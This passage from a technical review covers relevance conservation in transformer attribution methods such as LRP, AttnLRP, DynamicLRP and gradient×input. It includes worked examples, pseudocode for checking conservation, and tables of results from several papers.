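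Stop-gradients have to be added to each model's code by hand. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid this with DynamicLRP, which defines rules for 47 basic tensor operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, and applies them along the computation graph that PyTorch records for backpropagation. A new architecture built from the same operations needs no new rules.

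The graph stores only the values needed to compute derivatives. The derivative of a + b with respect to each term is 1, so PyTorch does not store a or b. But an LRP rule that divides relevance according to the sizes of a and b needs both. DynamicLRP uses what Lee and Millan Arias call a promise. It postpones the division, continues backward through the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, and then completes the postponed steps.

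Gradient×input doesn't have this problem, because an addition passes its derivative on to both terms. It can also give different scores. Lee and Millan Arias illustrate the missing values with a rule that divides relevance in proportion to |a| and |b|, which ignores their signs. Bach and colleagues had earlier given this division as their example of a bad rule.

Lee and Millan Arias prove that their method's running time grows with the size of the graph at the same rate as an ordinary backward pass, but the constant factor is considerable. They compared its speed and peak memory on ViT-B/16, a transformer for images, with those of ordinary gradient×input and AttnLRP, an earlier set of LRP rules for transformers.

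| Method | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient×input | 59.89 | 2.1 GB |
| AttnLRP | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| DynamicLRP | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |

DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the graphs of 15 models, including Llama 3.2, Whisper and Mamba. This coverage doesn't guarantee that relevance is conserved in a particular model, because conservation depends on what each rule does with the relevance it receives.

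## How should relevance be divided between the factors of a product, and should attention weights get a share?

Splitting a product's relevance between its two factors conserves the total as long as the shares sum to 1, so preferring one split requires some other justification. The choice matters most in attention, where it determines whether the queries and keys receive any relevance.

### Equal shares

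The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each member of a group the average amount they add to the payoff when they join, taken over every possible joining order. For f = uv, let a factor count as 0 until it joins. The first factor to join then adds nothing, and the second adds the whole product. Each factor comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets ½uv, which matches both the half rule and integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

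Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP* that the Shapley value assigns each of a product's N factors 1/N of the product. They also derive this equal split from a Taylor expansion at the current input, by subtracting gradient×input's overcount evenly from the factors' scores.

The Shapley argument for equal shares depends on using zero as the reference for both factors. Zero is reasonable for the two projections in a gated MLP, which are ordinary activations. It is less natural for an attention weight, because softmax never returns exactly 0 and the weights always sum to 1. If the reference for the weight A is instead the uniform attention weight A₀, and the reference for the value v is still zero, the Shapley method assigns ½(A − A₀)v to the weight and ½(A + A₀)v to the value. With A = ¾, A₀ = ½ and v = 2, the product is 1.5, of which the weight gets 0.25 and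 the value gets 1.25. Under this reference, the weights get no relevance when attention is uniform.

### Everything to the signal

The signal-take-all rule for LSTMs gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, because a gate is a number between 0 and 1 and can only scale the signal. If the signal is −0.8 and the gate is 0.5, the product is −0.4, and it is negative because of the signal. The half rule, which splits relevance equally, would give the gate −0.2, even though opening the gate fully would make the product more negative. Signal-take-all also conserves relevance regardless of which function computes the gate.

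In experiments on LSTMs, the half rule, which splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product, ranked words hardly better than chance. This gave some support to the rule that assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Arras and colleagues point out that holding attention weights constant is the same rule, with the attention weight as the gate and the value vector as the signal.

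For gated MLPs, the evidence favours equal shares. Achtibat and colleagues compared two rules on LLaMA 2, one treating SiLU(g) as a constant gate and the other splitting the relevance equally between SiLU(g) and u. They scored each rule with a removal test like that of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, replacing tokens' embeddings with zeros and measuring the area between the two curves of the model's logit. The equal split improved the ranking, raising the area from 2.09 to 2.50 on film reviews and from 9.49 to 10.93 on Wikipedia text. One plausible reason is that either factor could carry the content. Unlike an LSTM gate, SiLU(g) has no upper limit and can be negative, and g is a projection of the same input as u.

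### Rescaling the two operands

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, take another approach to the matrix product of attention weights and values. They apply the layer-wise relevance equation to each operand in turn, treating the other as fixed, and then rescale the results. If the incoming relevance is S and the operands' unscaled scores sum to S_u and S_v, the rescaled totals are

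S · |S_u| / (|S_u| + |S_v|) and S · |S_v| / (|S_u| + |S_v|)

The scaled scores add up to S by construction. For a matrix product, each operand's unscaled scores sum to the full S, because the product is linear in each operand separately. Both fractions are therefore ½, and the method gives the same scores as the half rule.

The rescaling makes a difference at residual additions, where Chefer and colleagues also use it. An addition already conserves relevance, but its scores can be very large when the terms nearly cancel. For example, if the terms are 10 and −9, and their sum has a relevance of 1, the scores are 10 and −9. Rescaling changes them to 0.53 and 0.47. This keeps each total between 0 and S, which prevents the scores from exploding over many layers. But the second term now has a positive score even though it lowered the sum. Bach and colleagues' example of a bad rule has the same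 fault.

The published experiments don't show how much the rescaling helps, because none of the paper's three ablations removes it. To produce the final maps, the method multiplies relevance by the gradients of the attention weights, discards negative products and multiplies the results across layers, so the maps no longer divide up the logit.

### Three factors and two bracketings

Equal shares become ambiguous when a product has more than two factors, because they depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example f = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, x₃ receives 12 and the product x₁x₂ receives 12, which is then split into 6 each for x₁ and x₂. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ receives 12 instead.

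| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise halving of (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Pairwise halving of x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Joint three-way split | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Ordinary gradient×input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The two networks return the same output for every input, yet x₁ gets twice as much relevance in one as in the other. This violates implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that an attribution method give the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. Ordinary gradient×input satisfies it because derivatives depend only on the function. The half rule changes the derivatives at each multiplication, so its scores also depend on how the programmer arranged the multiplications.

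Someone who studies a network's internal steps may accept scores that depend on those steps. But in this example, the choice of brackets doesn't affect what the network does with its inputs, and programmers often make such choices for speed.

The joint split, which is the N-factor rule that Achtibat and colleagues proved, answers the objection for a pure product. It gives 8, 8 and 8 for either bracketing, as does integrated gradients from zero. But when an addition comes between the multiplications, the scores again depend on how the expression is written. Take x₁(x₂x₃ + x₄) at (2, 3, 4, 1), where the output is 26. The outer product has two factors, so the scores are 13, 6, 6 and 1. If the network computes x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄ instead, the joint split applies to the first term, and the scores are 9, 8, 8 and 1. Transformers have this structure throughout, because each block's output is added to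 the residual stream before the next block multiplies it. Avoiding the ambiguity would mean expanding the whole network into a sum of products, which is impractical.

In a small attention network without softmax, You and colleagues tested the effect of bracketing. Such a network multiplies queries, keys and values directly, so it can compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV). Pairwise halving gives the values half of the relevance and the queries a quarter in the first case, and the reverse in the second. Both versions used the same weights, trained to recognise MNIST handwritten digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, and had an accuracy of 85%.

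They compared the scores with each other and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the predicted digit's logit changes when one pixel is set to zero. The table gives Pearson correlations averaged over images, where 1 means perfect agreement up to scale and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Method | Between the two versions | With leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise halving | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |
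| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 |

A joint split would give the queries, keys and values a third each in both versions, so it would remove the disagreement between them. It would not necessarily bring the scores closer to leave-one-out. If the network has no biases, its output is homogeneous of degree three, and a joint split gives the same scores as integrated gradients from zero. Integrated gradients had no positive correlation with leave-one-out here. (The negative sign is hard to interpret, because You and colleagues scaled every map to sum to 1, and this reverses all the signs in a map whose total is negative.)

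### Passing relevance through the softmax

A standard transformer applies softmax to the query-key product before multiplying by the values. Ali and colleagues treat the resulting attention weights as constants, so the values receive all the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues object that this makes the relevance scores less faithful and rules out attribution to neurons in the query and key projections.

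Their method, AttnLRP, gives half of the relevance to the weights and half to the values. It passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the attention logits, then divides the logits' relevance equally between queries and keys. With ℓₖ for the attention logits and Aₖ for the weights, the softmax rule is

R(ℓₖ) = ℓₖ · (R(Aₖ) − Aₖ · Σⱼ R(Aⱼ))

Arras and colleagues prove that this is gradient×input with the softmax's ordinary derivative. AttnLRP therefore needs no special backward code. A user can apply the half rule to every product, including the query-key product, and leave the softmax unchanged. On Llama 3.2 1B, their gradient×input implementation ran about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as the original, which computes relevance explicitly at each layer.

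To see whether the softmax rule conserves relevance, add it up over all positions:

Σₖ R(ℓₖ) = Σₖ ℓₖ · R(Aₖ) − ℓ̄ · Σⱼ R(Aⱼ), where ℓ̄ = Σₖ Aₖ ℓₖ

If all the logits equal ℓ, both terms on the right are ℓ times the total relevance of the weights, so they cancel and the sum is zero. A head that attends uniformly therefore passes zero total relevance from its weights to its queries and keys.

With unequal logits, some of the weights' relevance passes through the softmax. In the earlier two-position example, the vectors were 1 and 2, the weights ¼ and ¾, and the output 1.75. The values and the weights each get 0.875. The softmax passes on 0.103 of the weights' share, which is half of the covariance term derived earlier for attention. The other 0.772 is lost, so the total relevance falls from 1.75 to 0.978.

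When attention is sharply focused, the softmax passes almost no relevance back to the logits. If the logits of the same two positions differ by 7, the second position gets 99.9% of the attention. The weights receive a relevance of about 1, and the softmax passes on about 0.003. The queries and keys determined that the head would read 2 rather than 1, but they receive almost no relevance, because a small change in the logits would barely alter the weights.

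Another problem is that adding the same number to every logit changes the logits' individual scores but not the attention weights. In the two-position example, logits of 0 and 1.10 get scores of 0 and 0.10. Logits of 10 and 11.10 produce the same weights and output, but get scores of −0.94 and 1.04. This happens because the rule multiplies each derivative by the logit's value, while softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

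### How AttnLRP accounts for the missing relevance

Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing relevance to a bias inside the softmax. LRP already treats relevance that goes to a layer's ordinary biases as conserved, and they argue that softmax has a similar bias. When every logit is zero, softmax over N positions still returns 1/N for each, so the logits can't be responsible for that part of the output.

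The argument is persuasive when the logits are zero. In general, though, the rule leaves over Aₖ · (1 − ℓₖ + ℓ̄) for position k, not a constant 1/N. With two positions and weights of 0.02 and 0.98, the leftovers are about 0.10 and 0.90. The leftover is whatever the derivatives don't account for, like the implicit biases that Srinivas and Fleuret define for smooth activations, so the total is correct by definition. Arras and colleagues state that the softmax rule does not conserve relevance. Even in a model without biases, AttnLRP's token scores generally don't sum to the logit.

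Rules that force the softmax to conserve relevance are unstable. Chefer and colleagues pass each attention weight's relevance unchanged to the corresponding logit, and other researchers have spread the leftover relevance evenly over the logits. Under either rule, a logit of zero can receive relevance, which the next rule in the backward pass then divides by zero plus a tiny stabilising constant. Achtibat and colleagues tried both rules on LLaMA 2 with a question about a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest, and the scores reached magnitudes of about 10¹⁵. With AttnLRP or constant attention weights, the scores stayed between −4 and 4.

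Splitting relevance equally between attention weights and values also distorts the comparison between paths. The values pass on only half of a head's relevance, and most of the other half can be lost in the softmax. Relevance along a path through the values in m attention layers is therefore divided by 2^m, while relevance along the residual connections is not scaled down.

### Tests on language models

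Despite these faults, AttnLRP ranked tokens better than constant attention weights in tests by Achtibat and colleagues. Their ablation started with constant attention weights and constant gates, and its first step changed only the attention rules. This step raised the area between the removal curves on LLaMA 2 from 1.72 to 2.09 on film reviews and from 7.85 to 9.49 on Wikipedia text. They also asked two models questions about a passage and measured how often the highest-scoring token lay in the answer. The rate rose from 50% to 70% for Mixtral 8x7b and from 90% to 94% for Flan-T5-XL. For image transformers, where the two approaches did almost equally well, they recommend skipping the softmax if speed matters.

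You et al. got a different result with BERT, an encoder model that reads a whole text at once. They used versions trained to classify sentiment in short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). To get the leave-one-out scores, they masked one token at a time and measured the change in the predicted class's logit. The table gives the average correlation with these scores and then the gap between two removal curves, where a larger gap is again better.

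| Method | SST correlation | SST gap | IMDB correlation | IMDB gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

(Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers and ignores the rest of the model.)

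On SST, constant weights agree much better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does, although AttnLRP has a slightly larger removal gap. On IMDB, the correlations are practically equal and constant weights have the larger gap. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated tokens, which would make removing any single token less informative.

The SST result is surprising because masking a token also changes how the other tokens attend to one another. Leave-one-out scores include that effect, while treating the attention weights as constant omits it. AttnLRP includes an estimate of it, yet correlates less well with leave-one-out. You et al. blame the softmax rule, partly because it extrapolates from a derivative at one point. But AttnLRP also halves the relevance that goes through the values, so their experiment doesn't show which of the two differences lowers the correlation.

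They also switched individual BERT layers from AttnLRP to constant weights. On SST, switching the first three of the 12 layers raised the correlation only from 0.22 to 0.23, while switching the last six raised it to 0.55, above the 0.52 for switching all 12. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in middle and late layers. The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well, since switching the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20 and switching the first seven raised it to 0.30.

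Arras and colleagues tested attributions against grammar instead of removing tokens. Their dataset has about 28,000 Wikipedia sentences in which at least one noun of the opposite grammatical number stands between the subject and its verb. They attributed the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms to the input tokens. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which a subject token had one of the two highest scores. LRP here refers to the version that holds attention weights constant. ALTI-Logit also holds attention weights and normalisation divisors constant, but it does not trace relevance back through the MLPs. Arras and colleagues did not adapt it to BERT.

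| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient×input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | – | 68.8 | 77.5 | 29.2 | 8.0 |
| BERT large | – | 56.0 | 64.1 | 21.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 86.7 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 26.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 88.5 | 82.3 | 77.9 | 32.1 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0 | 69.0 | 88.4 | 36.5 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.4 | 74.7 | 88.5 | 37.7 | 24.1 |

On GPT-2 and Llama, ordinary gradient×input did little or no better than random scores, and every method with a modified backward pass did far better. The comparison of LRP with AttnLRP was mixed, since giving the attention weights a share helped on BERT and Llama but hurt on GPT-2. The BERT results also differ from those of You and colleagues, who found that holding the weights constant worked as well or better on the same architecture when they measured agreement with leave-one-out. The grammatical standard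 is also imperfect, because a model can predict the right verb form partly from words other than the subject.

Arras and colleagues say they do not yet understand why the ranking changes between model families. Gated MLPs may explain part of it. AttnLRP divides relevance differently from LRP at every product, including those inside Llama's MLPs. In the LLaMA 2 ablation, roughly half of AttnLRP's gain came from the gated MLPs and the rest from attention, which suggests that this difference matters. But gating can't be the whole explanation, because AttnLRP also did better on BERT, which has ordinary MLPs.

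Arora and colleagues treat attention weights as constants and use the half rule in the gated MLPs. Unlike AttnLRP, this combination conserves relevance, but neither the ablation nor the grammar test includes it. Running it on Llama would show how much of AttnLRP's lead there depends on giving the attention weights a share of the relevance.

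## How is conservation checked, and what does a failed check reveal?

Conservation is an equation between two numbers, so anyone with the scores can check it. The check is useful even when a proof guarantees conservation, because one missing stop-gradient breaks the equality without changing the model's output.

### Checking the total

The basic check compares the chosen output with the sum of all the scores, including those of the biases.

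```
put the model in evaluation mode
f_orig = chosen logit or logit difference, from the original model
f      = the same quantity, from the model with the changed backward pass
backpropagate from f

S = sum of x * grad(x) over all tokens and coordinates
B = sum of b * grad(b) over all biases

forward error  = |f - f_orig|
absolute error = |f - S - B|
relative error = |f - S - B| / |f|
```

The forward error comes first because scores that sum correctly are not useful if the output has changed. For example, someone who rewrites a normalisation layer and forgets its learned scale can get scores that sum exactly to the output of a different model.

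A logit difference, such as "are" minus "is", needs only one backward pass, starting from the difference. Differentiation is linear, so each token's score is its score for "are" minus its score for "is", and these scores must sum to the difference between the two logits.

S must cover everything that enters the first layer, including punctuation and any start-of-sequence marker. B must cover every bias, including the ones LayerNorm adds after rescaling. PyTorch sums each bias's gradient over all token positions, so one multiplication per bias is enough.

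Mehri and colleagues call the absolute error the completeness error and define it for any attribution method A:

CE(f, x, A) = ‖f(x) − Σᵢ A(f)(x)ᵢ‖

For a single output, the double bars mean the absolute value. The metric is intended as a sanity check on the theory and the code, and was computed on only 100 random ImageNet images.

An absolute error of 0.5 hardly matters for a logit of 200 but is serious for a logit of 0.6. The relative error accounts for this, but it becomes very large when the output is close to zero, as logit differences often are. Dividing the absolute error by the average magnitude of the output over the dataset avoids this problem. Reporting the largest error along with the median also helps, since a fault that affects only some inputs may not change the median.

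Checking conservation on one input is not enough, because errors can cancel. Suppose the half rule is left out for f = x + y² − z². At (2, 1, 1), the output is 2 and the scores are 2, 2 and −2, which sum to 2. The check passes even though the last two scores are double what they should be. At (2, 2, 1), the output is 5 but the scores sum to 8, so checking this second input reveals the error.

### Equality and correlation

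Correlation between the summed scores and the outputs is a weaker test than equality. If every sum is twice the output, the scores fail to account for the output, but the correlation is still 1. The same is true if every sum is 5 too low, as could happen if the check left out a bias in the last layer.

The correlation can also be low when the sums are nearly right. Suppose all the outputs lie between 10.0 and 10.2 and the sums are off by about 0.1 in either direction. The relative error is only about 1%, but the errors are as large as the differences between the outputs, so the correlation is weak.

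A scatter plot of sums against outputs is more informative than either number alone. If conservation is exact, every point lies on the diagonal. Points along a line with a slope of 2 suggest doubling, and points along a line parallel to the diagonal suggest a missing constant.

### Finding the component at fault

The backward pass that produces the input scores also produces the derivatives at every layer, so the user can compare the total relevance of the residual stream with f at every depth. In a model with biases, the total must include the terms for all later biases. If the totals match f from the output back to layer 9 but not at layer 8, the fault lies between layers 8 and 9.

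The next step is to test the components of that block in isolation:

```
x = saved input of the component, detached from the network
y = component(x), using the changed backward pass
h = random numbers, one for each coordinate of y
g = derivative of sum(y * h) with respect to x
c = sum of b * grad(b) over the component's biases
compare sum(x * g) + c with sum(y * h)
```

Here h replaces the derivative of f with respect to y. Random numbers work because a correctly changed component conserves relevance regardless of the rest of the network. Detaching x also removes relevance that reaches the same activation by other routes, such as the residual connection, and would distort the comparison.

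If h is instead the real derivative of f, the check measures how much the fault matters for this particular output. The difference between the two sums is then safer to report than the conservation ratio, which can become very large when the outputs' relevances nearly cancel.

Conservation can be tested at an even finer level, since Lee and Millan Arias state it for every tensor operation, such as a single addition, rather than for whole layers. Some failures at this level are harmless. To compute its divisor, RMSNorm squares the coordinates, averages the squares and takes the square root. If ε is 0, these operations have conservation ratios of 2, 1 and ½ under ordinary backpropagation. The squaring and the square root fail, but the divisor as a whole conserves relevance because 2 · 1 · ½ = 1. Only the failure in the division that follows matters.

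Other rules conserve relevance by construction, so checking them tests only whether the code implements the rule. For example, Lee and Millan Arias pass relevance through activation functions such as ReLU and GELU unchanged, and their example rule for addition splits relevance into shares that always sum to 1. But AttnLRP's softmax rule, which they use for the language model Flan-T5, does not conserve relevance, so an exact check should fail there even if the code is correct.

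### From symptom to cause

Each omission from the backward pass or the sum produces a different error. The ratios in the table follow from the earlier derivations.

| Result of the check | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward error above rounding level | New code changes the output, or dropout is on | Compare activations with the original model, layer by layer |
| Total is near zero just before a normalisation layer | Divisor not held constant | The layer's ratio is about ε / (ε + variance), or ε / (ε + mean square) for RMSNorm |
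| Ratio of exactly 2 at a gated MLP | Half rule missing | Every neuron has the same ratio |
| Ratio at a gated MLP varies between neurons | Activation function's multiplier not held constant | The ratio depends on the gate input |
| Ratio of ½ at a product | Half rule applied although one factor is already constant | Removing either change restores the sum |
| Ratio at an attention head varies between examples | Attention weights not held constant | Detaching the queries and keys restores the sum |
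| Remainder equals the bias terms | Biases left out of the sum | Add b · ∂f/∂b for every bias |
| Remainder equals the scores of the position vectors | Only the token embeddings were scored | Score the sum of token and position vectors |
| Small error with no consistent sign | Rounding | The error shrinks at higher numerical precision |

The total at the embeddings can have any size, so the near-zero total may not be visible there. The table therefore refers to the layer rather than the input.

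Several faults often occur together, and correcting one can make the total worse, as in the earlier worked example. Working backward from the output is therefore best, because the total at any depth depends only on the components after it.

### Totals in trained models

Ali and colleagues checked conservation in two trained models by plotting the sum of the scores against the output, with one point per example. One model classified the sentiment of film-review sentences from SST-2. The other, a two-layer transformer for graphs, recognised MNIST digits divided into small patches. They compared ordinary gradient×input with their own version, which holds attention weights and normalisation divisors constant.

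Ali and colleagues' version came much closer to the diagonal on both datasets. For ordinary gradient×input on MNIST, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs, so higher outputs tended to come with lower sums. They call this surprising and do not explain it. One possible cause is the final normalisation layer, which in a pre-norm model makes the embeddings' total relevance the negative of the block outputs' total. If the block outputs' total rises with the model's output, the embeddings' total must fall.

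Ali and colleagues attribute the small errors that remained in the corrected version to biases in the linear layers. That is plausible, but they also left the activation functions with their ordinary derivatives, and a smooth activation would add its own error. Including the bias terms in the sum would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Mehri and colleagues measured the completeness error on seven image transformers. The table gives three of them and the average over all seven.

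| Method | ViT-L | EVA2-S | CLIP-H | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 13.6 | 8.9 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| Ordinary gradients, biases included | 11.4 | 9.5 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.5 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| LRP rules of Ali and colleagues | 29.5 | 1233.1 | 15.4 | 216.1 |
| AttnLRP | 11.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| All corrections, biases included | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

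Only the last method passes, with an error that rounds to zero on all seven models. Adding the bias terms to ordinary gradients makes the error larger on average. Integrated gradients should exactly match the change in output from a zero baseline, but its numerical approximation is off by 6.2 on average.

The rules of Ali and colleagues, which correct attention and normalisation but not the other components, produce the largest errors. On EVA2-S, the gated MLPs are probably part of the cause, because these rules do not correct the doubling. But the error is 139.4 on BEiT2-L, whose MLPs are not gated. Missing biases may explain more of the error, since the rules give scores only to the inputs. DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution forward through the layers, had an average error of 199.1 in a version that also leaves out biases. The comparison does not include the fully corrected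 input scores without their bias terms, which would have shown how much of the output comes from the biases.

These are absolute errors, and Mehri and colleagues do not report the size of the outputs, so an error of 8.3 could be most of a typical output or a small part of it. This doesn't matter for the method with an error of zero, but it makes the failures hard to compare between models.

### Relevance carried by position

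Transformers need information about the order of their inputs, and some models supply it by adding a learned position vector to each embedding. If E is a token's embedding, P its position vector and g the gradient with respect to their sum, the relevance of the sum is

(E + P) · g = E · g + P · g

A user who scores only E leaves out the position vectors' relevance. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) measured this relevance in DeiT, a family of image transformers. The position vectors carried 16.75% of total relevance in the Tiny model, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base.

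These figures show that position can account for much more than rounding error, but they may not equal the share of the logit that a user would find missing in a conservation check. Bakish and colleagues keep only positive contributions in their final scores, while the check needs the negative ones too. Their method also builds on AttnLRP, which loses relevance in the softmax, so their total may already differ from the logit.

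Bakish and colleagues argue that earlier LRP methods violate conservation by ignoring position. For position vectors, whether these methods violate conservation depends on what the user counts as the input. Some methods, such as that of Ali and colleagues, already score the sum E + P. For these, Bakish and colleagues add a way to separate the two terms.

Llama and many other language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on position. If the attention weights are treated as constant, this rotation receives no relevance, and the scores still sum to the logit. Bakish and colleagues pass relevance back through the softmax so that the rotation receives a share. Their proof of conservation assumes that the underlying method conserves relevance, which AttnLRP does not.

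### Whole vectors and rounding error

A language model computes all its logits from one final vector, so it is possible to check every coordinate of that vector instead of a single logit. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this with what he calls the detached Jacobian. It consists of one matrix of derivatives for each input token, computed with stop-gradients on the normalisation divisors, the attention weights and the activated branch of each gated MLP. If conservation holds, multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding up the results gives the final vector:

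y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺ xᵢ

In Llama 3.2 3B, the vector has 3,072 coordinates, so this involves 3,072 conservation checks. It also takes much more compute, because ordinary backpropagation needs a separate backward pass for each coordinate.

Golden tested two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The relative error (the standard deviation of the reconstruction error divided by that of the vector) was about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers. The ordinary derivatives did not reproduce the vector.

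These errors are about what rounding would produce, since 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits and 16-bit numbers about three. By this rough standard, a relative error of 10⁻³ in another check would be unremarkable in 16-bit arithmetic but would suggest a fault in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding alone can produce a larger relative error when large scores cancel. If scores of about 1,000 and −990 sum to 10, a rounding error of one part in a million in each score becomes about one part in ten thousand in the total, so it is sensible to compare the error with both the output and the sum of the absolute scores.

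One prompt is a small sample, but a coding error would be unlikely to leave thousands of coordinates correct in six models. The result does not favour any particular way of dividing relevance, because the check is passed both by Golden, which gives all of a gated product's relevance to one branch, and by the half rule, which divides it equally.

### Comparing two prompts

Circuit research uses scores that multiply the derivatives by the difference between two prompts. These scores can fail to sum to the difference in output even when the code is correct.

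Let x be the first prompt's embeddings, x′ the second's, and g the changed gradient computed on the first. In a model without biases, conservation gives x · g = f(x), so the scores sum to

(x − x′) · g = f(x) − x′ · g

The true difference is f(x) − f(x′). The two agree only if x′ · g equals f(x′), that is, if the coefficients frozen on the first prompt also give the right output for the second. They generally do not, because each prompt has its own replacement model. Golden likewise finds that the detached Jacobian reproduces the output only at the input where it was computed, not at nearby inputs.

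For the product f = uv at (3, 4), the output is 12. The ordinary gradient is (4, 3), so the gradient×input attributions sum to 24, twice the output. The half rule gives (2, 1.5) instead, and the attributions then sum to 12, as conservation requires.

| Second input | True difference | Sum with ordinary gradient | Sum with half rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 11 | 17 | 8.5 |
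| (0, 0) | 12 | 24 | 12 |

The half rule is exact when the second input is zero, the comparison it was designed for. For a small change, it gives half of the true difference, while the ordinary gradient is accurate. Between these extremes, neither is reliable. Changing the backward pass so that the scores sum to one output can therefore make them worse at accounting for the difference between two outputs.

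To rule out a coding error, a user can run the ordinary conservation check on each prompt separately. If both pass, any remaining gap comes from the difference between the two sets of frozen coefficients, and the user can report its size with the scores. If the scores must sum to the difference between the two outputs, the user can instead run integrated gradients with the second prompt as the baseline, using enough steps to keep the numerical error small.

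## Does a correct sum make the scores faithful?

Scores that sum exactly to the output can still misrepresent the model, and a wrong sum doesn't necessarily prevent scores from ranking the inputs well. In experiments, the corrections that restore the sum usually improve the scores, but they also have other effects, so it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from conservation.

### Sums, rankings and removals

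Conservation is not sufficient for faithfulness. A method that gives the whole logit to the first token of every prompt and nothing to the others passes the conservation check with zero error, but its scores contain no information about the model beyond its output.

Conservation is not necessary for a good ranking either. Doubling every score makes the sum wrong by a factor of two but doesn't change the order. A reader can still use the scores to find the five tokens that mattered most, but needs the right total to say that a token supplied 30% of the logit.

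Even when the scores come from exact derivatives and sum correctly, they may not predict what happens when an input is removed. The bias-free network f = relu(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ returns the larger of its two inputs. At (5, 4.9) the output is 5, and gradient×input gives scores of 5 and 0. But setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 0.1, to 4.9, because x₂ is then the larger input. The score of 5 correctly identifies x₁ as the source of the output, but it is 50 times the effect of removing x₁. A language model might behave similarly when a prompt states the answer twice.

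In this example, removing one input changes the output by 0.1 and removing the other doesn't change it, so the effects sum to 0.1, not 5. Scores that sum to the output can't equal the single-removal effects unless those effects also sum to the output. For the earlier product 3 · 4, ordinary gradient×input matches the removal effects of 12 and 12, while the half rule gives 6 and 6. A method can therefore do worse on leave-one-out tests, such as those of You and colleagues, because it conserves relevance.

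### What conservation at every component rules out

Nobody proposes the first-token method, and requiring conservation at every component is much stricter than requiring a correct total at the inputs. A component without biases conserves relevance in every network only if Jx = y, where x is its input, y is its output, and J is again the matrix of its derivatives in the changed backward pass.

For an activation function such as SiLU or GELU, J is a single number, so the conservation equation has only one solution when the input isn't zero, which is the output divided by the input. For a product uv, J has two entries but there is still only one equation, so we can choose how to split the relevance between the factors.

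RMSNorm on N coordinates leaves more freedom in choosing J, because there are only N equations for its N² entries. But if each coordinate may receive relevance only from its own normalised value, J must be diagonal, and the only solution for nonzero coordinates is to treat the divisor as a constant. Linear layers already conserve relevance with their ordinary derivatives. Keeping those derivatives and correcting the other components leaves far less freedom than requiring only that the final total be right.

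Checking this requirement also reveals distortions that change the ranking. In the earlier example, 3a + 2b², ordinary gradient×input put the two inputs in the wrong order. A component check would trace the error to the square, and the half rule corrects both the total and the order.

Some bad rules still conserve relevance at every component. Weights of 2 and −1 on the two factors of a product conserve it as well as equal halves do, but in the earlier gated-neuron example they reversed the sign of both scores. Checking conservation at every component therefore catches many errors, but a rule that passes may still be a bad one.

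### Two impossibility theorems

Srinivas and Fleuret's theorem, published in 2019, concerns piecewise linear functions, which equal w · x + b within each region of the input space, with a different w and b for each region. They consider maps that contain one number per input, and they define two desirable properties:

- A map is complete if some fixed formula recovers the output from the map and the input.
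- A map has weak dependence on the input if it stays the same throughout a region, so it describes the region's linear function instead of the particular point.

They prove that no map can have both properties for every piecewise linear function, because N scores can't represent the N + 1 numbers in w and b, unless a contrived code packs two numbers into one by interleaving their digits. For example, the gradient equals w throughout a region, so it has weak dependence, but w and x determine only w · x, not b.

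Conservation is a strict form of this completeness, in which multiplying the map by the input and summing the results must give the output. In a network with biases, input scores that always sum to the output must therefore use information from outside the local linear function, as integrated gradients does. The theorem does not imply that such scores are unfaithful, and a user can avoid the conflict by scoring the biases separately or using a network without them. The theorem also does not apply directly to transformers, because they are not piecewise linear.

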